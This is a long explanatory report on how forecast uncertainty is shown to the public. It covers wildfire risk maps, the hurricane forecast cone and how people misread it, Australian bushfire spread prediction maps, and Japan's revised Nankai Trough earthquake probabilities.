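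*Communicating Uncertainty and Risk in Air Quality Maps* (2020) tested another way to show uncertainty, using participants who had recently experienced wildfire smoke. Seeing the uncertainty made them more cautious. Their decisions best matched their own tolerance for risk when they saw a set of small maps and reasoned about frequencies. A fire agency could similarly show ten simulated fires side by side, so that residents could count how many reach their town. The smoke study supports this only indirectly, because breathing bad air for an afternoon differs from escaping a fire.

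### Rules for drawing the bands

The experiments support some design rules better than others.

| Rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Use darker colours for higher risks | Strong within the evacuation game, with the same bias in three experiments |
| Avoid faint transparent overlays on a pale background | Fairly strong, from three experiments by one team, though Cheong's grey overlay did not have the same effect |
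| Draw clear borders between bands | Moderate, since borders helped in some comparisons but did not cure the problem with transparency |
| Give bands clearly different hues for people in a hurry | Moderate, from Cheong's experiments under time pressure |
| Print the probability range for a place beside the map | Weak, since researchers tested text and maps separately, not together |
| Put band edges at probabilities where the advice changes | Untested, but it follows from the cost-loss rule |

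The rules on darkness and hue can conflict. In a scale that runs from green through yellow to red, yellow is often the lightest colour, so a medium risk could look smaller than a low one. A scale from yellow through orange to dark brown avoids this problem because it grows steadily darker as the hue changes, but nobody has compared it with a full spectrum when people have only five seconds to decide.

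Designers usually give the lowest probability band the palest colour, and volunteers almost always chose to stay in that band when its range was 10–40%. An agency that wants people to leave at those probabilities should make the band easy to see and print "leave now" on it, because people are unlikely to leave based on the colour or range alone.

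## Drawing the edge of a forecast area on hurricane maps

Borders between probability bands made some of the wildfire maps easier to use, but a border can make the ground outside it look safe. This often happens with the forecast cone, the white shape on hurricane maps that shows where a storm's centre will probably go. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has published the cone since 2002, and television stations redraw it in their own colours.

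### Building the cone from past errors

The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* (2026) describes a method with four steps:

1. Forecasters predict where the storm's centre will be at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead.
2. For each of these times, NHC measures how far its official forecasts from the past five years were from the storms' actual positions.
3. It finds the distance that two-thirds of those errors did not exceed and uses it as the radius of a circle around the forecast point.
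4. It encloses the area that the circles sweep out along the track, then leaves the circles off the map.

The table gives the 2026 radius, in nautical miles, for four of the eight times.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic | Eastern and central Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 39 | 37 |
| 48 | 62 | 56 |
| 72 | 95 | 78 |
| 120 | 200 | 138 |

The Atlantic circle for day five is 400 nautical miles (about 460 miles) across. Every storm in the same ocean basin gets the same circles that year, however erratic it is. Slower storms have shorter cones because their circles lie closer together. The cone's shape therefore depends partly on the storm's speed and doesn't show how confident forecasters are about that storm.

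The two-thirds figure applies to each circle separately. A storm that arrives late may be outside its 72-hour circle but still inside the cone. But a five-day forecast has eight circles, so the chance that the storm stays within all of them is lower than two-thirds.

NHC has used the two-thirds rule since 2007. Before that, each circle's radius was the average error over the previous ten years (National Hurricane Center, 2026). The circles shrink as forecasts improve, and most of the Atlantic ones are 4–8% smaller in 2026 than in 2025. Storms have not become smaller, so a narrower cone can leave more of the damage outside it.

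### Danger outside the cone

The cone does not show how far the wind extends, how high the sea will rise or where heavy rain will fall. In an interview published by the National Weather Service after Hurricane Ian in 2022, Jamie Rhome of the National Hurricane Center said that communicating hazards was "something the cone was never intended to do".

Hurricane Ian, which killed at least 161 people, came ashore near Fort Myers, Florida, less than 36 hours after the forecast track had pointed to the Tampa Bay area. *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season* (Henson, 2026) describes how the storm veered towards the right-hand edge of the cone while its surge flooded the coast well beyond that edge, as far south as Naples.

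Many people think the cone's edge is the limit of the danger, which researchers call the containment effect. In the largest survey on this, Evans, Broad and colleagues showed a cone map to 2,847 Florida residents in 2019 and asked true-or-false questions about it (*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”*, 2021).

| Mistaken belief | Share who held it |
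|---|---|
| The cone shows all possible paths of the storm's centre | 48% |
| Areas outside the cone are not predicted to be damaged | 48% |
| The map shows the size of the storm | 44% |
| The map shows where damage will occur | 40% |
| The dotted part of the cone, for days four and five, shows the storm at its largest | 58% |

Only 18% answered all four true-or-false questions about the cone itself correctly. Guessing would produce that result about 6% of the time, so respondents did know something, but not much. Someone who guessed would get half of the questions wrong on average, so the 48% may include many people who had no firm belief about the cone. The statement about damage is also ambiguous, since the cone doesn't predict damage anywhere.

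Some respondents may have misunderstood the questions or answered carelessly. When asked how much the letters on the map would worry them, 29% were most worried by "D", for a tropical depression, and 26% by "M", for a major hurricane. The sample was also younger and better educated than Florida's population. Older and higher-income respondents gave more correct answers, but more educated respondents gave fewer on some questions.

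### A storm that seems to grow

The cone widens because forecasts become less accurate further ahead, but many people think the storm itself is growing. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) compared the cone with a map showing many separate possible paths for the storm's centre. It analysed the answers of 179 students at the University of Utah, few of whom had experienced a hurricane.

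Each map showed the storm's starting size or wind speed and the position of an oil rig. The students had to assume that the storm would hit the rig, then choose the storm's size or wind speed on arrival from a nine-step scale. Neither map contained information about changes in size or strength, so the right answer was the starting value.

At the middle of the forecast, students who saw the cone chose a hurricane size 0.69 steps larger (about 20% in diameter) than students who saw the tracks, and a wind speed 0.85 steps higher. Afterwards, 70% of the cone group agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger over time, compared with 39% of the track group.

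This is another deterministic construal error. An earlier experiment by Ruginski and colleagues (2016), which Padilla and colleagues summarise, found the same problem with three versions of the cone: one with a centre line, one without a line, and one with stronger colour where the storm was more likely to go. With all three, people expected more damage at the centre of the forecast later in the storm's path than earlier, but with a set of tracks they expected less damage later.

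A computer model of visual attention picked out the cone's border and centre line as its most eye-catching features. This fits the idea that people notice the widening outline first and then look for something physical it could represent. However, the model doesn't predict what people think, and the 39% figure shows that a map can suggest a growing storm even without a border.

### The line to Tampa

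Many versions of the cone also have a line through the middle that joins the forecast positions of the storm's centre. The line attracted criticism after Hurricane Charley in 2004. *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) reconstructs the case from surveys, interviews and newspapers.

From 5 a.m. on 12 August until 11 a.m. the next day, NHC's maps showed the line for Hurricane Charley's forecast track running to Tampa Bay. At 2 p.m. that day, NHC moved the line to Charlotte County, about 100 miles south. Charley struck Punta Gorda, in that county, less than two hours later with winds of 145 mph. Many residents had not evacuated. Yet NHC's director pointed out that the area had been inside the cone for four days and under a hurricane warning for 24 hours.

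A government survey found that 53% of people in the zones most exposed to hurricanes around Tampa Bay evacuated for Hurricane Charley, compared with 31% in similar zones on the southwest coast, which includes Charlotte County. About half of those who stayed on the southwest coast said they would have left if the storm had appeared to be heading directly for them. In each area, between 57% and 68% of respondents called the cone map very important to their decision.

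The survey does not prove that the line caused people to stay. Broad and colleagues point out that official notices, housing, transport, pets and earlier storms also affect evacuation. Respondents had seen different versions of the cone, and some stations had already removed the line. People who stayed also had a reason to blame the forecast afterwards.

After Hurricane Charley, the National Weather Service asked the public to choose between three designs and received 962 responses. The existing map, with the line, got 540 votes. A version with coloured circles instead of the line and dots got 201, and one with the dots but no line got 121. One person said they had mentally joined the dots, which defeated the purpose of removing the line. The respondents were volunteers with an interest in forecasts, and many preferred the existing map simply because they were used to it. NHC now publishes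 the cone both with and without the line.

### When one track crosses your house

A map of many tracks has no single line or hard border. One of the journalists interviewed for *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* described simulating a storm 1,000 times and drawing every path. The storm's centre is more likely to pass where the lines are dense. In the experiment on size and wind speed, 53% of people who saw the tracks recognised that forecasters were less certain further ahead, compared with 39% of those who saw the cone.

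But separate tracks cause a new error, because people give too much weight to a line that crosses the place they care about. Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students maps with two oil rigs about 100 km apart and asked which would suffer more damage. One rig was closer to the centre of the forecast and therefore more likely to be hit. On every map, one of the two rigs lay on a track and the other between tracks.

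Students picked the more distant rig in 12 of 688 trials when the closer rig was on a track, and in 304 of 688 (44%) when the more distant rig was on a track. A second group of 35 students could also answer that the damage would be equal. In the trials where they chose one of the rigs, they picked the more distant one in 1 of 481 when the closer rig was on a track, and in 238 of 420 when the more distant rig was.

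The exact position of each track depends largely on which simulations the map includes. Another set from the same forecast would put the tracks elsewhere, but the overall pattern would be similar. People who live under an isolated track may overestimate their risk, and people in a gap between dense tracks may wrongly feel safe, which is more dangerous. Drawing more tracks would fill the gaps, but hundreds of overlapping lines are hard to tell apart.

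Households mainly need to know how likely dangerous conditions are at their own address, and neither display shows this. Some data journalists prefer maps that use colour to show the chance of hurricane-force winds in each area. A household can compare that chance with its action threshold, which it cannot do with the cone. NHC already publishes similar maps. Its page for *Potential Tropical Cyclone Five* (2026) offers wind probabilities and the earliest reasonable arrival time of tropical-storm-force winds alongside the cone. Far fewer people seem to look at these products than at the cone. Over five days in 2017, as Hurricane Irma neared Miami, the cone map received more than 70% of page views on NHC's website, according to Henson.

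### Inland warnings and a longer cone

*Service Change Notice 26-27* (Rhome, 2026) lists three changes that NHC made to its standard cone map in May 2026. The map now shows wind watches and warnings inland as well as along the coast. Pink and blue hatching marks places under both a hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning. The cone is now solid white for all five days, whereas days four and five used to be dotted.

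At the same time, NHC began publishing an experimental cone beside the standard one. To make it, NHC splits each past forecast error into an along-track error, which is how far the storm was ahead of or behind its forecast position, and a cross-track error, which is how far it was to the left or right. NHC then draws an ellipse instead of a circle at each forecast point, using the 90th percentile of the errors, and joins the ellipses into a cone.

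Ellipses suit these errors because forecasters tend to misjudge a storm's speed more than its direction, especially four or five days ahead. A circle has to be wide enough to cover errors in speed, even though those errors mostly lie along the track. NHC's Robbie Berg told Henson that moving to 90% therefore adds more to the cone's length than to its width.

### From 67% to 90%

If the ellipses were drawn to hold 90% of storm centres, 10 in every 100 centres would fall outside them at each forecast time, down from about 33.

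The effect on the cone's area depends on the shape of the errors. Suppose that both kinds of error follow a bell curve, and that the standard deviation along the track is 1.5 times the standard deviation across it. The share of centres outside an ellipse that extends *k* standard deviations in each direction is

e<sup>−*k*²/2</sup>.

This is 10% when *k* is about 2.15. The present circle, which contains two-thirds of the same errors, has a radius of about 1.86 cross-track standard deviations. The new ellipse would extend about 15% further to each side than the circle and 73% further forward. The table applies these figures to an Atlantic storm that travels in a straight line at 10 knots for five days.

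| Cone | Centres outside at each forecast time | Distance from day-five point to the side | Distance from day-five point to the far end | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles holding 67% | 33% | 200 nautical miles | 200 nautical miles | Present size |
| Circles holding 90% | 10% | 300 nautical miles | 300 nautical miles | About 70% larger |
| Ellipses holding 90% | 10% | 230 nautical miles | 350 nautical miles | About 40% larger |

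More than half of the area the ellipses add is beyond the day-five position, so it affects people with several days left to prepare. The larger area still has a considerable drawback. Henson warns that a much larger cone could include more people who go year after year without serious damage, and they might stop paying attention. Officials base evacuations largely on the risk of storm surge, though, and the cone is not an evacuation zone.

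The 10% figure also depends on how NHC combines the two errors. An ellipse that holds 90% of storm centres must be larger than one whose length and width each come from a separate 90th percentile. If the errors were independent and followed bell curves, separate percentiles would give a *k* of 1.645, and 26% of centres would fall outside. NHC says it expects the centre to be within each ellipse 90% of the time, which it can check against future storms.

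### Which misreadings the new maps address

| Misreading | Effect of the 2026 changes |
|---|---|
| Places outside the cone are safe | Inland warnings can show dangerous wind outside the cone, but the map still omits surge and rain |
| The cone contains every possible track | The experimental cone makes this less wrong, but one centre in ten would still fall outside |
| The storm grows as the cone widens | Both cones still widen |
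| The dotted area shows the storm at its largest | The standard cone no longer has a dotted area |
| The storm will follow the centre line | Neither change addresses this |

The inland warnings are probably the most useful change, because they mark hazards instead of possible positions of the storm's centre. But they cover only wind, and Hurricane Helene killed more than 100 people in and around western North Carolina in 2024 mainly through flooding.

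The experimental cone should reduce complaints about failed forecasts, because people judge a numerical forecast largely by whether the outcome falls inside its range. Fewer complaints would not mean that people understood the cone better. People who already treat the edge as a limit might trust it more if storms crossed it less often, and would then be less prepared for the one storm in ten that crossed it.

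The 2026 season provided little evidence about how often storm centres stay inside their forecast areas. The Atlantic had ten named storms but only one hurricane, Isaias, which made landfall near Destin, Florida, on 9 October, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). Lucey (2026), in *2026 Hurricane Season ends on a quiet note*, counts four landfalls on the US Gulf Coast. Even if all four storms had stayed inside their forecast areas, this would be weak evidence that the areas hold more than two-thirds of centres, because areas that hold exactly two-thirds would contain all four about 20% of the time, assuming the storms were independent.

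The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, which gives NHC more forecasts for checking the ellipses. NHC will still need several seasons, because errors vary from year to year and can be larger in El Niño years such as 2026. NHC collected public comments on the experimental cone until 30 November, but comments mainly show what people like. To find out whether the new cone reduces the misreadings, researchers would have to show each version to a separate group and ask both groups the same questions about places outside the edge.

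## Publishing predicted fire spread during a bushfire

For bushfires, as Australians call wildfires, the closest equivalent of the forecast cone is the fire spread prediction map. Neale, Miller and colleagues (2023) define it in *Role and value of predictive service products* as a map of a fire's predicted extent over a given period. A typical map marks the burnt ground and shades the areas the fire could reach in three successive periods, such as the next 6, 12 and 24 hours. The shading shows people when the fire might reach their house, but not how likely it is to do so.

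Australian agencies already publish incident warning maps, which divide the land by official warning level. "Advice" is the lowest level. "Watch and Act" means conditions are changing and people should start to protect themselves, and "Emergency Warning" means they must act immediately. The warning levels therefore imply what people should do, but not when the fire might arrive. A prediction map shows only the predicted arrival time. The two maps can also cover different areas, so a house may be in the 24-hour band of the prediction map but outside every warning area.

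### Maps made for fire managers

Fire agencies use maps of predicted fire spread to decide where to send crews and whom to warn. They rarely showed these maps to the public until the "Black Summer" of 2019–20, when agencies in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory posted some on social media. Miller, Neale and colleagues (2025) report in *Putting predictions in public* that residents valued the maps and that official inquiries called for agencies to share more of their predictions. In *The Predictions in Public Project*, Begg (2025) also attributes agencies' interest in publishing predictions to better technology, public expectations and political pressure.

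The managers who first used these maps knew how to read them. Analysts often model a severe outcome that is less likely than a milder one, because managers have to prepare for it, and managers learn to take the result "seriously not literally". Suppose an agency correctly draws each outline so that one fire in ten will burn beyond it. Out of 20 fires, about 18 will stay inside their outlines. People who expected each fire to fill its outline could count most of those 18 as false alarms.

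In 2022, Miller and colleagues interviewed 44 professionals from across Australia. Half worked in public information and the rest in fire prediction or incident control. None opposed releasing the maps, but many wanted to reserve them for the most dangerous fires. One recalled showing a map at a community meeting and persuading people to leave who would otherwise have stayed.

Interviewees worried most that the public would take an estimate as fact. People just outside the predicted area might think they were safe, and others might rely on an old map still circulating on social media. Interviewees also feared losing trust if a few predictions did not come true. One remembered "some doozy predictive maps" whose predictions had come nowhere near happening.

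Some interviewees expected lawsuits over wrong predictions. Miller and colleagues point out that Australian agencies have considerable legal protection, so this fear may be about reputation. One interviewee saw a risk in not publishing, because the agency might have to explain to a coroner why it had used a map itself but kept it from residents. Others worried about the extra work, since every published map prompts questions, or about the political backlash from telling 100,000 tourists to leave.

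These interviews show only what professionals expect the public to do. Miller and colleagues describe a shared "mythology of the public as fragile and easily confused". Several interviewees said their own colleagues had trouble with existing warning products.

### A survey with 44 maps

The Predictions in Public project, funded by the research centre Natural Hazards Research Australia, set out to test these expectations. It began with a national survey of maps already in use, and the centre's *Predictions in Public Work Package 5 final report* (2025) describes the survey's purpose. Researchers and fire agencies then designed new maps together, as the centre's *Predictions in Public Development of Fire Prediction Map Concepts* (2025) explains.

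*Predictions in public* (Dootson, McKay and colleagues, 2025) tested the new maps on 3,507 people from an online panel between December 2023 and January 2024. Everyone read about a fire near Perth that had burned for four days and would probably turn towards the suburb of Roleystone when the wind changed. Each person then saw a Facebook post containing one of 44 maps, assigned at random. A black star on the map marked where they should imagine they were. Four warning maps were shown to 317 people and 40 prediction maps to 3,190, with each person seeing only one map and about 80 people seeing each map.

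Those who saw a prediction map could tick several descriptions of it.

| What the map shows | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Where the bushfire will go | 75% |
| The worst-case scenario | 53% |
| Where people must evacuate from | 53% |
| Where burning embers may spread | 52% |

The answer about evacuation is the clearest mistake, because agencies use official warnings, not prediction maps, to tell people when to leave. The first two answers conflict if taken literally, since a fire usually falls short of its worst case, yet at least 28% of respondents must have ticked both. Ticking "where the bushfire will go" looks like a deterministic construal error, but the list did not include "where the bushfire could go", so people who understood the map may have ticked the closest answer.

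When respondents described the map in their own words, most correctly mentioned the area the fire had affected and its predicted path. Dootson and colleagues do not say how many respondents made each kind of mistake. One person whose star was just outside the shading asked whether that meant "no impact".

Many people also seem unsure which kind of map they are looking at. About 22% said they had used a fire spread prediction map before and 44% did not know whether they had, although agencies had released very few of these maps by then. Of those surveyed, 92% said they would look for a prediction map during a fire and 91% said they would look for a warning map.

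### Belief in the 6-, 12- and 24-hour predictions

Respondents rated how likely the fire was to spread as shown within each period. The table gives average ratings out of 100.

| Group | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves better at reading maps | 62 | 67 | 72 |
| Rated themselves worse at reading maps | 54 | 57 | 62 |
| Had experienced a bushfire | 60 | 64 | 70 |
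| Had not experienced a bushfire | 57 | 61 | 66 |

Belief rose with the length of the forecast in every group, even though the wind has more time to change over 24 hours than over 6. Respondents may have been rating the chance that the fire would reach the highway, which is higher over 24 hours than over 6. They could then sensibly give the longer period a higher number and still doubt the exact outline. Respondents had also read in the scenario that the fire might reach the highway within 24 hours, which may have made the last band more believable.

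Confident map readers believed the 24-hour prediction most. People who felt they needed to know much more about bushfires also believed it slightly more than others (69 versus 66). Dootson and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of how quickly a fire can change in 24 hours. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the higher ratings from people who had experienced a bushfire. Nobody tested respondents' map reading. The confident readers also gave higher ratings for trust and danger, so they may have tended to choose higher numbers in general.

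### Colours, fills and borders

The 40 prediction maps used shades of red, shades of grey or the official warning colours. Their bands had a solid, dotted or hatched fill, or a fill that grew lighter from one band to the next. Some maps had a dashed border or a marked evacuation route.

| Feature | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Colour | People trusted the warning colours (5.8 out of 7) more than red or grey (5.6 each), and felt more afraid than with red. They found red clearer than grey but were less likely to seek direction from emergency services after seeing it |
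| Fill | People trusted solid fills (5.8) more than fills of graded lightness (5.6) |
| Border | With a solid border, people were more likely to say they would check the emergency app and stay away from the area |
| Evacuation route | With a route marked, people were more likely to say they would go to the evacuation centre |

The survey report's summary differs from its detailed results on two points. According to the summary, red made people more likely to seek direction from emergency services, but the detailed results show that it made them less likely to. The summary also states that people trusted solid fills more than hatched ones, whereas the detailed results report an advantage for solid fills only over graded lightness.

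All the effects were small. Marking an evacuation route raised the share of people who intended to go to the centre by at most 4 percentage points, and a solid border changed intentions by at most about 8 points. None of the four features affected how much danger people saw or how much they believed the prediction. Of the 64 combinations of a feature and an outcome that Dootson and colleagues list, 8 were significant, compared with about 3 expected by chance alone.

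Lightness had a clearer effect in the American evacuation game, but its volunteers had to judge the danger from the map or a short sentence. Here everyone had already read that a dangerous fire was coming.

### Inside and outside the shading

The position of the star mattered somewhat more than the design. People whose star was inside the predicted area saw more danger and were more likely to say they would leave for an evacuation centre (by at most 10 points) or another safe place (by at most 7). Those outside it were more likely to look for further information, a sensible response to an uncertain boundary.

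This survey gives little support to professionals' fear that people outside the line would feel safe. Respondents outside the area on two prediction maps in the warning colours still rated the danger at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. Those outside the area on a warning map with a full written message rated it only 5.1, and they were the least likely to plan to leave for another safe place. The prediction maps had no such message, so the difference may be due to the text. No respondent saw a warning map and a prediction map together, as people would in a real fire, so the survey cannot show what a prediction adds to a warning.

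People who felt they already knew enough about bushfires were slightly more likely to say they would do nothing or stay without a plan. All these answers describe what people intended to do in a single imaginary fire, when they were in no danger and most lived in other states. The star also marked their location on the map, so they didn't have to find it themselves. Respondents rated how easy the map was to understand, but the survey had few questions with a right answer, such as where the fire was burning now.

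### What residents did with maps in real fires

For *Predictions in Public*, Kuligowski, Perry and colleagues (2025) interviewed 94 people in parts of Victoria, Tasmania, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory that had recently had bushfires. Some had checked maps 20 to 50 times a day. A resident quoted in Dootson and Kuligowski's *Predictions in Public* (2024) said, "We were really living off it." Slow updates and conflicting sources had led some people to postpone decisions.

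Residents strongly wanted predictions of fire spread, along with confidence intervals to show how far the fire might differ from the predictions. When a map lacked something they wanted, such as the wind direction or the position of the fire front, they often guessed it.

Kuligowski and colleagues also showed participants warning and prediction maps of their own area. For every map, participants disagreed about which place was the most dangerous. Some were unsure how to use a prediction that covered a very large area, and others misunderstood the risk in the grey, burnt ground. For the places they considered dangerous, participants suggested leaving if the roads were safe, staying to defend the house or following the household's bushfire plan.

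### Red areas and jagged edges

The project's six focus groups revealed misreadings that the survey could not measure. Dootson, McKay and colleagues (2025) describe the groups in another report titled *Predictions in Public*. They showed 34 people in Queensland, South Australia and Western Australia a map of a simulated fire near them and another of a fire in an unfamiliar place, introducing each map with a short video from a fire agency.

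Red marked the area the fire could reach in the first few hours. Many participants noticed it first, and some thought it showed where the fire was burning now. Some who made this mistake then overlooked the symbols for the active fire edge and the burnt ground. A few participants thought the burnt ground would be a safe way out, until others pointed out that it could flare up again.

The survey's weak results for colour do not contradict this, because the survey measured trust, fear and intentions. Someone can trust a map, feel afraid and plan to leave, and still be wrong about where the fire is.

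Participants generally trusted the modelling, though the video had just told them that the modelling used the best scientific information. They thought any errors would come from the weather, especially the wind. Unlike the survey's respondents, they considered the first period more certain than the later ones, because the wind would have less time to change. Talking through the bands one by one may have made the question clearer than a rating scale did.

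The shape of the prediction also affected how certain it seemed. The South Australian map had jagged edges and narrow fingers of predicted fire, which some participants took as a sign of accuracy. One man objected that so much detail "breeds a false sense of security", because it made one paddock look safe and the next dangerous. A simulation can produce a detailed edge even when the fire can't be predicted that precisely.

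Two of the three maps showed warning areas on top of the predictions, and many participants found the combination hard to read. Some expected the colours to match and did not understand why a red prediction extended into an orange Watch and Act area. On the Queensland map, the warning colours nearly hid the palest prediction band. The South Australian map showed only predictions, but some people treated the whole shaded area as Watch and Act, and others noticed that it had no instructions on what to do.

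Participants agreed that they would leave if they were in a red area. In the last band or just outside it, some would prepare while others would wait for smoke or flames, a new map or a visit from emergency workers. Waiting for smoke can leave too little time to escape, yet people seem to do it in real fires, since some of the residents interviewed had left only after seeing heavy smoke or showers of embers. On the unfamiliar map, where participants imagined themselves on holiday, almost everyone would have left at once.

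Because these findings come from group discussions with 34 people, they cannot show how common any of the reactions is. They are better evidence of how a misreading starts and what else it leads people to miss.

### Design advice

In a March 2026 summary, Dootson, McKay and colleagues advise agencies to give clear directions for reading the map, because the first feature people notice shapes how they interpret the rest. The focus group results suggest putting the active fire edge and the burnt ground at the top of the legend and labelling the burnt ground "burnt area", which participants understood better than "incident area". Agencies should also direct people to the current warning map and say when the next update will come. About 40% of survey respondents expected real-time updates, which agencies may not be able to provide.

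The advice on outlines and time bands is less settled. Dootson and colleagues warn that a detailed outline can look more accurate than it is, but participants also distrusted the straight edges of the warning areas. Nobody has compared smooth and jagged versions of the same prediction. Three time bands led people to concentrate on the first and discount the later ones. A single band would avoid this but remove much of the timing information that participants valued. Some participants suggested an animation like a rain radar.

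The survey did not test the confidence intervals that residents had asked for. If analysts can support a figure, a sentence such as "about one fire in ten would burn beyond this line" would explain the outline better than a change of colour. Stating a figure would also let the agency check its maps' calibration over many fires.

### Victoria's maps in January 2026

Before the project was finished, it influenced a real release of prediction maps. Catastrophic fire weather threatened Victoria in January 2026, and Begg was in the State Control Centre when a request arrived to publish maps. Begg and a colleague, Angela Gardner, advised the staff on what to include, and the centre released nine maps within two days, according to Natural Hazards Research Australia's *Bushfire prediction maps to support safer, more informed communities*.

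The first two maps covered the Longwood and Mount Lawson fires. VicEmergency's accompanying statement of 8 January, *Bushfires could spread in catastrophic conditions* (2026), said that the fires were burning in the grey area and that the maps showed a "worst-case scenario" for the next 24 hours. It told people in the warning areas to leave immediately, people in the wider risk area to activate their bushfire plans, and the communities it named to leave that night or by 7 a.m. the next day.

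The wording addresses several of the problems from the focus groups by identifying the current fire and giving an action for each area. The next morning's version, VicEmergency's *Bushfires could spread in catastrophic conditions update 9 January 2026* (2026), extended the forecast to 11 p.m. and told people to check current warnings first. Checking matters because leaving can be more dangerous than sheltering once a fire is close.

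The label "worst-case" turned out to be too strong, because later that day VicEmergency's *Longwood fire could spread further in Catastrophic conditions Update 2* (2026) reported that the fire might affect a larger area and named places missing from the earlier lists, including Avenel, Bonnie Doon and Yea. A resident who had taken the morning's outline as the limit of the danger would have lost several hours in which to leave. An agency could avoid this by calling the outline a severe scenario and adding that the fire could spread further.

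Victoria's fires that summer burned more than 440,000 hectares, destroyed 451 homes and killed one person, according to the Legislative Council Environment and Planning Committee's *The 2026 summer fires across Victoria* (2026). The committee's chair credited firefighters, the official warning app and the message to leave early for preventing mass deaths. Residents received the prediction maps together with warnings and advice to leave, so the low death toll cannot show how much the maps helped to save lives.

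## Revising a forecast and reporting disagreement between models

A forecast can change because the danger has changed or because scientists have changed the calculation. When VicEmergency enlarged the area that the Longwood fire might reach, residents had good reason to think the danger had grown. Japan's Earthquake Research Committee, a government panel, revised a forecast for the second reason on 26 September 2025. It replaced its estimate of "around 80%" for the chance of a huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough in the next 30 years with two ranges, "60–90% or more" and "20–50%". According to Science Japan's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), the committee had never before listed two probabilities for one earthquake.

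The Nankai Trough runs along the seabed off Japan's Pacific coast, from Shizuoka to Kyushu. At least nine earthquakes of about magnitude 8 to 9 have struck there since 684, generally 100 to 150 years apart, and the last was in 1946. The government estimates that the next could kill up to 298,000 people.

### Two methods for one earthquake

Both methods assume that strain builds up between two plates until they slip, but they estimate the wait for the next slip differently.

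The method behind the higher range uses the dates of past earthquakes and how far the ground rose at the port of Murotsu in 1707, 1854 and 1946. It assumes that a longer wait follows a larger slip. An early version put the wait after the 1946 earthquake at about 90 years, according to the Seismological Society of Japan's (日本地震学会) *地震学的視点で捉える南海トラフ地震の臨時情報と防災対策のこれから* (2026). The next earthquake would then come in about 2036, well within the 30 years that began in 2025.

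The method behind the lower range uses only the dates of earthquakes since 1361. The last two intervals were 147 and 92 years, which average about 120. Adding 120 years to 1946 gives 2066, which is outside the 30-year window. The chance of an earthquake within the window is still substantial because the intervals vary widely.

For each method, the committee calculated how plausible each value of the probability was, then published a range that held 70% of the total. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's (地震調査研究推進本部) *「南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について」の発表に関する経過（報告）* (2026) shows that plausibility peaks at the top of the higher range, at 94.5% or more, which the committee rounds to "90% or more". Readers would therefore be wrong to take the midpoint, 75%, as the most likely value.

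The committee concluded that there was no scientific basis for ranking the two methods. The first uses more information, but its ground measurements cover only three earthquakes at one port. Critics say that the historical documents are ambiguous and that construction may have altered the ground, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?* The second method avoids these problems but does not account for the size of the last earthquake.

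The models' results already differed in 2013, when the committee calculated a chance of 6–30% from dates alone but put this in the explanatory notes and 60–70% in the main text. Some seismologists objected that the special method inflated Nankai's figure compared with other regions, where the committee uses only dates. Takeshi Sagiya of Nagoya University told The Japan Times in 2024 that the chance could be 30% or lower without models that Sagiya considered speculative.

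### Why the number changed

The published figure had risen several times before 2025, for reasons that the numbers alone do not show.

| Date | Published 30-year chance | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 60–70% | New edition of the assessment |
| 2014 | About 70% | Time had passed without the earthquake |
| 2018 | 70–80% | Time had passed without the earthquake |
| January 2025 | Around 80% | A rise of about 1 point, plus rounding |
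| September 2025 | 60–90% or more, and 20–50% | New calculations |

The Japan Meteorological Agency's (気象庁) *長期評価の地震発生確率値について* (2025) explained that the January change, which looked like a jump, did not mean the danger had suddenly increased. The 30-year window also moves. The 2013 figure covered the years to 2043 and the 2025 figure covered the years to 2055, so they are probabilities of different events.

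In September, scientists had found no new ground movement or other evidence that the danger had risen or fallen. The committee also placed both results in the highest of its three ranks, which starts at 26%, so the overall assessment stayed the same, although the lower range starts at 20%.

### Complaints from mayors and answers from residents

Takashi Namba, the mayor of Shizuoka, called the gap between the results "extremely confusing", according to Tokyo Weekender. Tatsuya Ito, the mayor of Tokoname, feared that the wider range would make people less careful. An official in Kochi Prefecture expected to focus on the higher probability.

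The committee's advisers on public communication had raised the same worries. They warned in the Headquarters' *広報検討部会（第８回）における主なご指摘概要と対応の方向性案* that two ranges without a simple message would confuse people, and that some would mistake the lower one for a drop in the danger. In the Headquarters' *「南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版）」一部改訂に関する広報検討部会から地震調査委員会への助言* (2025), they formally recommended explaining that the chance was still "high" and stressing the higher range whenever an authority needed a number. Their reasons were that people should act when in doubt and that a large change in the familiar figure would cause needless confusion.

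The committee followed this advice. It conceded that two figures might be harder to understand but defended them as the best scientific view available. The Japan Times quotes the committee's recommendation that "the higher chances of a Nankai Trough quake should be highlighted". Some Japanese news organisations replied that an excessively high probability could mislead people, and that the committee should separate scientific findings from policy decisions more clearly.

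In February 2026 the Headquarters surveyed 2,000 residents of ten prefectures where severe damage is expected. About 48% had heard of the revision, and the preliminary results below cover only those who had.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Remembered that the chance was "high" | 51% |
| Remembered "60–90% or more" | 42% |
| Remembered "20–50%" | 8% |
| Did not really understand the content | 8% |
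| Did not know how to turn it into action | 49% |
| Thought they should prepare properly | 61% |
| Thought they could prepare less than before | 2% |

What the mayor of Tokoname feared does not seem to have happened, at least among people who noticed the announcement. However, most had taken in only one message and one number, and so few remembered the lower range that the survey provides little evidence about how people respond to two conflicting ranges. Respondents also had to recall what they had thought five months earlier, and there was no comparison group that saw a different announcement.

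### One wide range and two conflicting ones

Science Japan warns that it is incorrect to combine the committee's two ranges into "20–90% or more". A single wide range suggests that one method gave an imprecise answer. Readers who imagine a bell curve inside it would think 55% is the most likely value, but 55% lies in the gap between the two ranges.

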